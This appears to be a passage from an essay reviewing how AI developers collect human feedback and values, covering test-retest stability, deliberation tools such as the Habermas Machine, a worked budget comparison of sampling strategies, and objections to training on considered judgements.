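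However, both procedures are designed to produce a shared label or rule, so neither requires asking annotators the same question again a few weeks later. Someone who accepts the group's label may return to her own view the next day. Only a later retest of private ratings, with a comparison group, would show whether this happens.

Recent large datasets have been collected without discussion. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) had 3,603 people in five countries compare answers according to their own opinions. More recent experiments have tended to use AI to prompt reflection. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* recorded people's opinions three times, with a group discussion between the second and third. The difference between those two answers therefore combines the effect of the discussion with ordinary noise, and there was no later round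 to separate them.

### Principles, values and an AI mediator

Developers can also ask people what rules a chatbot should follow, instead of asking them to compare answers. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on such rules. Anthropic then trained a model on the rules with broad support, a method it called Collective Constitutional AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on each other's short statements without discussing them, and software groups participants by how they voted. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* observes that systems of this kind may miss deeper engagement with people's reasons.

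Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman tried to elicit people's reasons directly in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). A chatbot asked 500 Americans how an AI should respond in difficult situations, such as when someone asks for advice about an abortion, and helped them describe what they thought was worth paying attention to. Participants then judged whether one person's value was wiser than another's in a given situation, and the researchers combined these judgements into a network called a moral graph.

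Neither project seems to have asked the same people the same questions again weeks later. Keswani and colleagues have since recommended collecting such descriptions to help explain why choices change, but their data suggest that people can't always describe how they decide. Participants who finished all five sessions scored how much each feature had influenced them. Those with the steadiest choices gave scores that matched their choices worst, apparently because they used only a few features but reported using more. This evidence is weak, since two similar comparisons found no significant difference between the groups. Still, a developer who collects values by interview should check them against people's choices.

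The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator built at Google DeepMind by Tessler and colleagues, has had the largest test. For *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), 5,734 people used the system or took part in comparisons with human mediators. A typical round took about 15 minutes:

1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
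2. The system drafts many possible group statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and holds a simulated election. Members then rank the leading statements themselves.
3. Members criticise the winning statement in writing, and the system produces revised versions.
4. Members rank these, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators, and their groups were less divided afterwards. The researchers mention no later survey of the participants in their 2026 account of these results, so we don't know whether people kept their new positions for even a week. The weekend in Dallas took far longer and had little lasting effect on policy views. The researchers also trained the system on participants' own rankings and ratings of statements, which are the kind of feedback whose stability is in doubt.

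Follow-up work has moved towards asking less of participants. *Habermolt* (2026) argues that a mediator can combine thousands of opinions but does not save participants the work of reading, writing and returning, so human attention limits how many can take part. It proposes having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. A representative could give the same answer every day, but this would not show whether the person it represents has a settled view. Finding that out would still require asking the person, preferably more than once.

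### Dividing a fixed budget

A developer with a fixed budget can ask more people once, ask the same people twice, or ask fewer people after a discussion. Suppose the developer can pay for 600 minutes of people's time to learn how the public would rate a chatbot's neutral answer on a contested subject, from 0 to 10. A quick rating takes a minute. People's true ratings have a variance of 4 and the error in a quick rating also has a variance of 4, so its reliability is 0.50. A discussion takes 15 minutes, including the rating, and halves the error variance. Then:

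variance of the average = (true variance + error variance / ratings per person) / number of people

The table gives the typical error in the average, which is the square root of this variance. The last column assumes that quick ratings are also 0.5 points too high because most people share a mistaken belief, and that discussion corrects it.

| How to spend 600 minutes | People | Typical error | Typical error with a shared mistake |
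|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone once | 600 | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| Everyone twice | 300 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Most once, 60 of them twice | 540 | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| Everyone once, after discussion | 40 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

If the developer wants an average and there is no shared mistake, asking more people once each is best. A second answer from the same person reduces only that person's own error, whereas an answer from a new person also reduces the chance that the sample is unusual. Discussion is better only if it removes a shared mistake, which in this example must be larger than about 0.37 points. Discussion can also add error. If the 40 people met in eight groups of five, and each group shifted its members' ratings together by an amount with a variance of 1, the error after discussion would rise to 0.52 and the advantage of discussion would disappear.

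An average across people is no use to an assistant that serves one person. Asking that person twice and averaging her answers would raise reliability from 0.50 to 0.67, as much as the discussion would, and would take two minutes of her time instead of 15. This assumes that she doesn't remember her first answer, so the developer would have to wait before asking again.

Asking 60 people twice is a good compromise, because it barely reduces precision and gives the developer a first measure of stability. Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest repeating a small set of questions, in reply to the objection that checking every answer would cost too much. Sixty people are enough to show that answers are noisy, but not to measure the noise precisely. If the test–retest correlation were 0.50, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.28 to 0.67.

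Testing whether reflection makes people's ratings more stable would not cost much either. If reflection halved the error, as discussion does in the example, a study with about 65 people who reflected and 65 who did not, each giving two ratings, would have an 80% chance of detecting this. The study would take about 20 hours of paid time, which would cost roughly $550 to $1,800 at the $28 to $90 an hour that annotators earned for the five-country dataset. It would need more people if they reflected in groups, or if many dropped out, as they did from the kidney study.

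Developers with limited budgets sometimes choose the questions they expect to improve the model most. These tend to be close calls, and Boerstler and colleagues found that answers to close calls were the least stable. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated people with unstable preferences and found that this strategy could do no better than picking questions at random, and sometimes did worse, though it still worked when the instability was small. A developer could therefore run a small retest to decide whether this strategy is worth paying for, and to find the questions on which reflection might help. Boerstler and colleagues think a single session may be enough where people have clear preferences, and their retests support this.

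### Objections to considered feedback

Some variation in people's answers shows how strong their preferences are. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses answer A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that training on this preference can be sensible. If a discussion led her to choose A every time, the reward model would learn that A is far better, although she may prefer it only slightly. Because people use chatbots without deliberating first, a developer who trains on considered judgements may also produce answers that users would approve of after a discussion they will never have. That may be right for medical advice, where a user's quick reaction can be a poor guide to her interests, but wrong for the tone of a greeting.

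Feedback collected after deliberation can also be less diverse, because some people are less likely to take part and because minority views can be lost when answers are combined. Deliberation takes more time than a quick rating, which is harder for someone with two jobs, and *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* warns that people with more time and resources can dominate structured consultations. AI facilitation may put off others. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which 1,850 people in Germany were less willing to join deliberation when AI ran parts of it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. When the discussion aims at a single label or statement, minority views may disappear from the data. This also happens in ordinary feedback collection, where developers often merge several people's judgements into one. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*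 (2025) reports that this teaches models to be just as decisive on questions that divide people as on those where they agree. Keeping each person's private answer after the discussion would avoid most of this loss of minority views.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises two criticisms of the Habermas Machine that apply more widely. Volpe argues that a system built to maximise agreement is based on a misunderstanding of deliberation, and that its namesake, the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, did not think discussion should aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández argues that the choices of training data, what to optimise and how to combine opinions all build in a view of what deliberation is for.

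The organiser makes these choices, and moderators and witnesses can change people's answers even when the organiser has no stake in the result. An AI developer usually does have a stake. If a company writes the briefing about its own chatbot, or has its own model interview the participants, the participants' considered answers may shift towards what the model already does, and training on them would strengthen that bias. A retest would not detect this. To check for it, a developer could randomly assign participants to interviewers built on different companies' models, or to a human interviewer, and compare the answers before using any of them for training.
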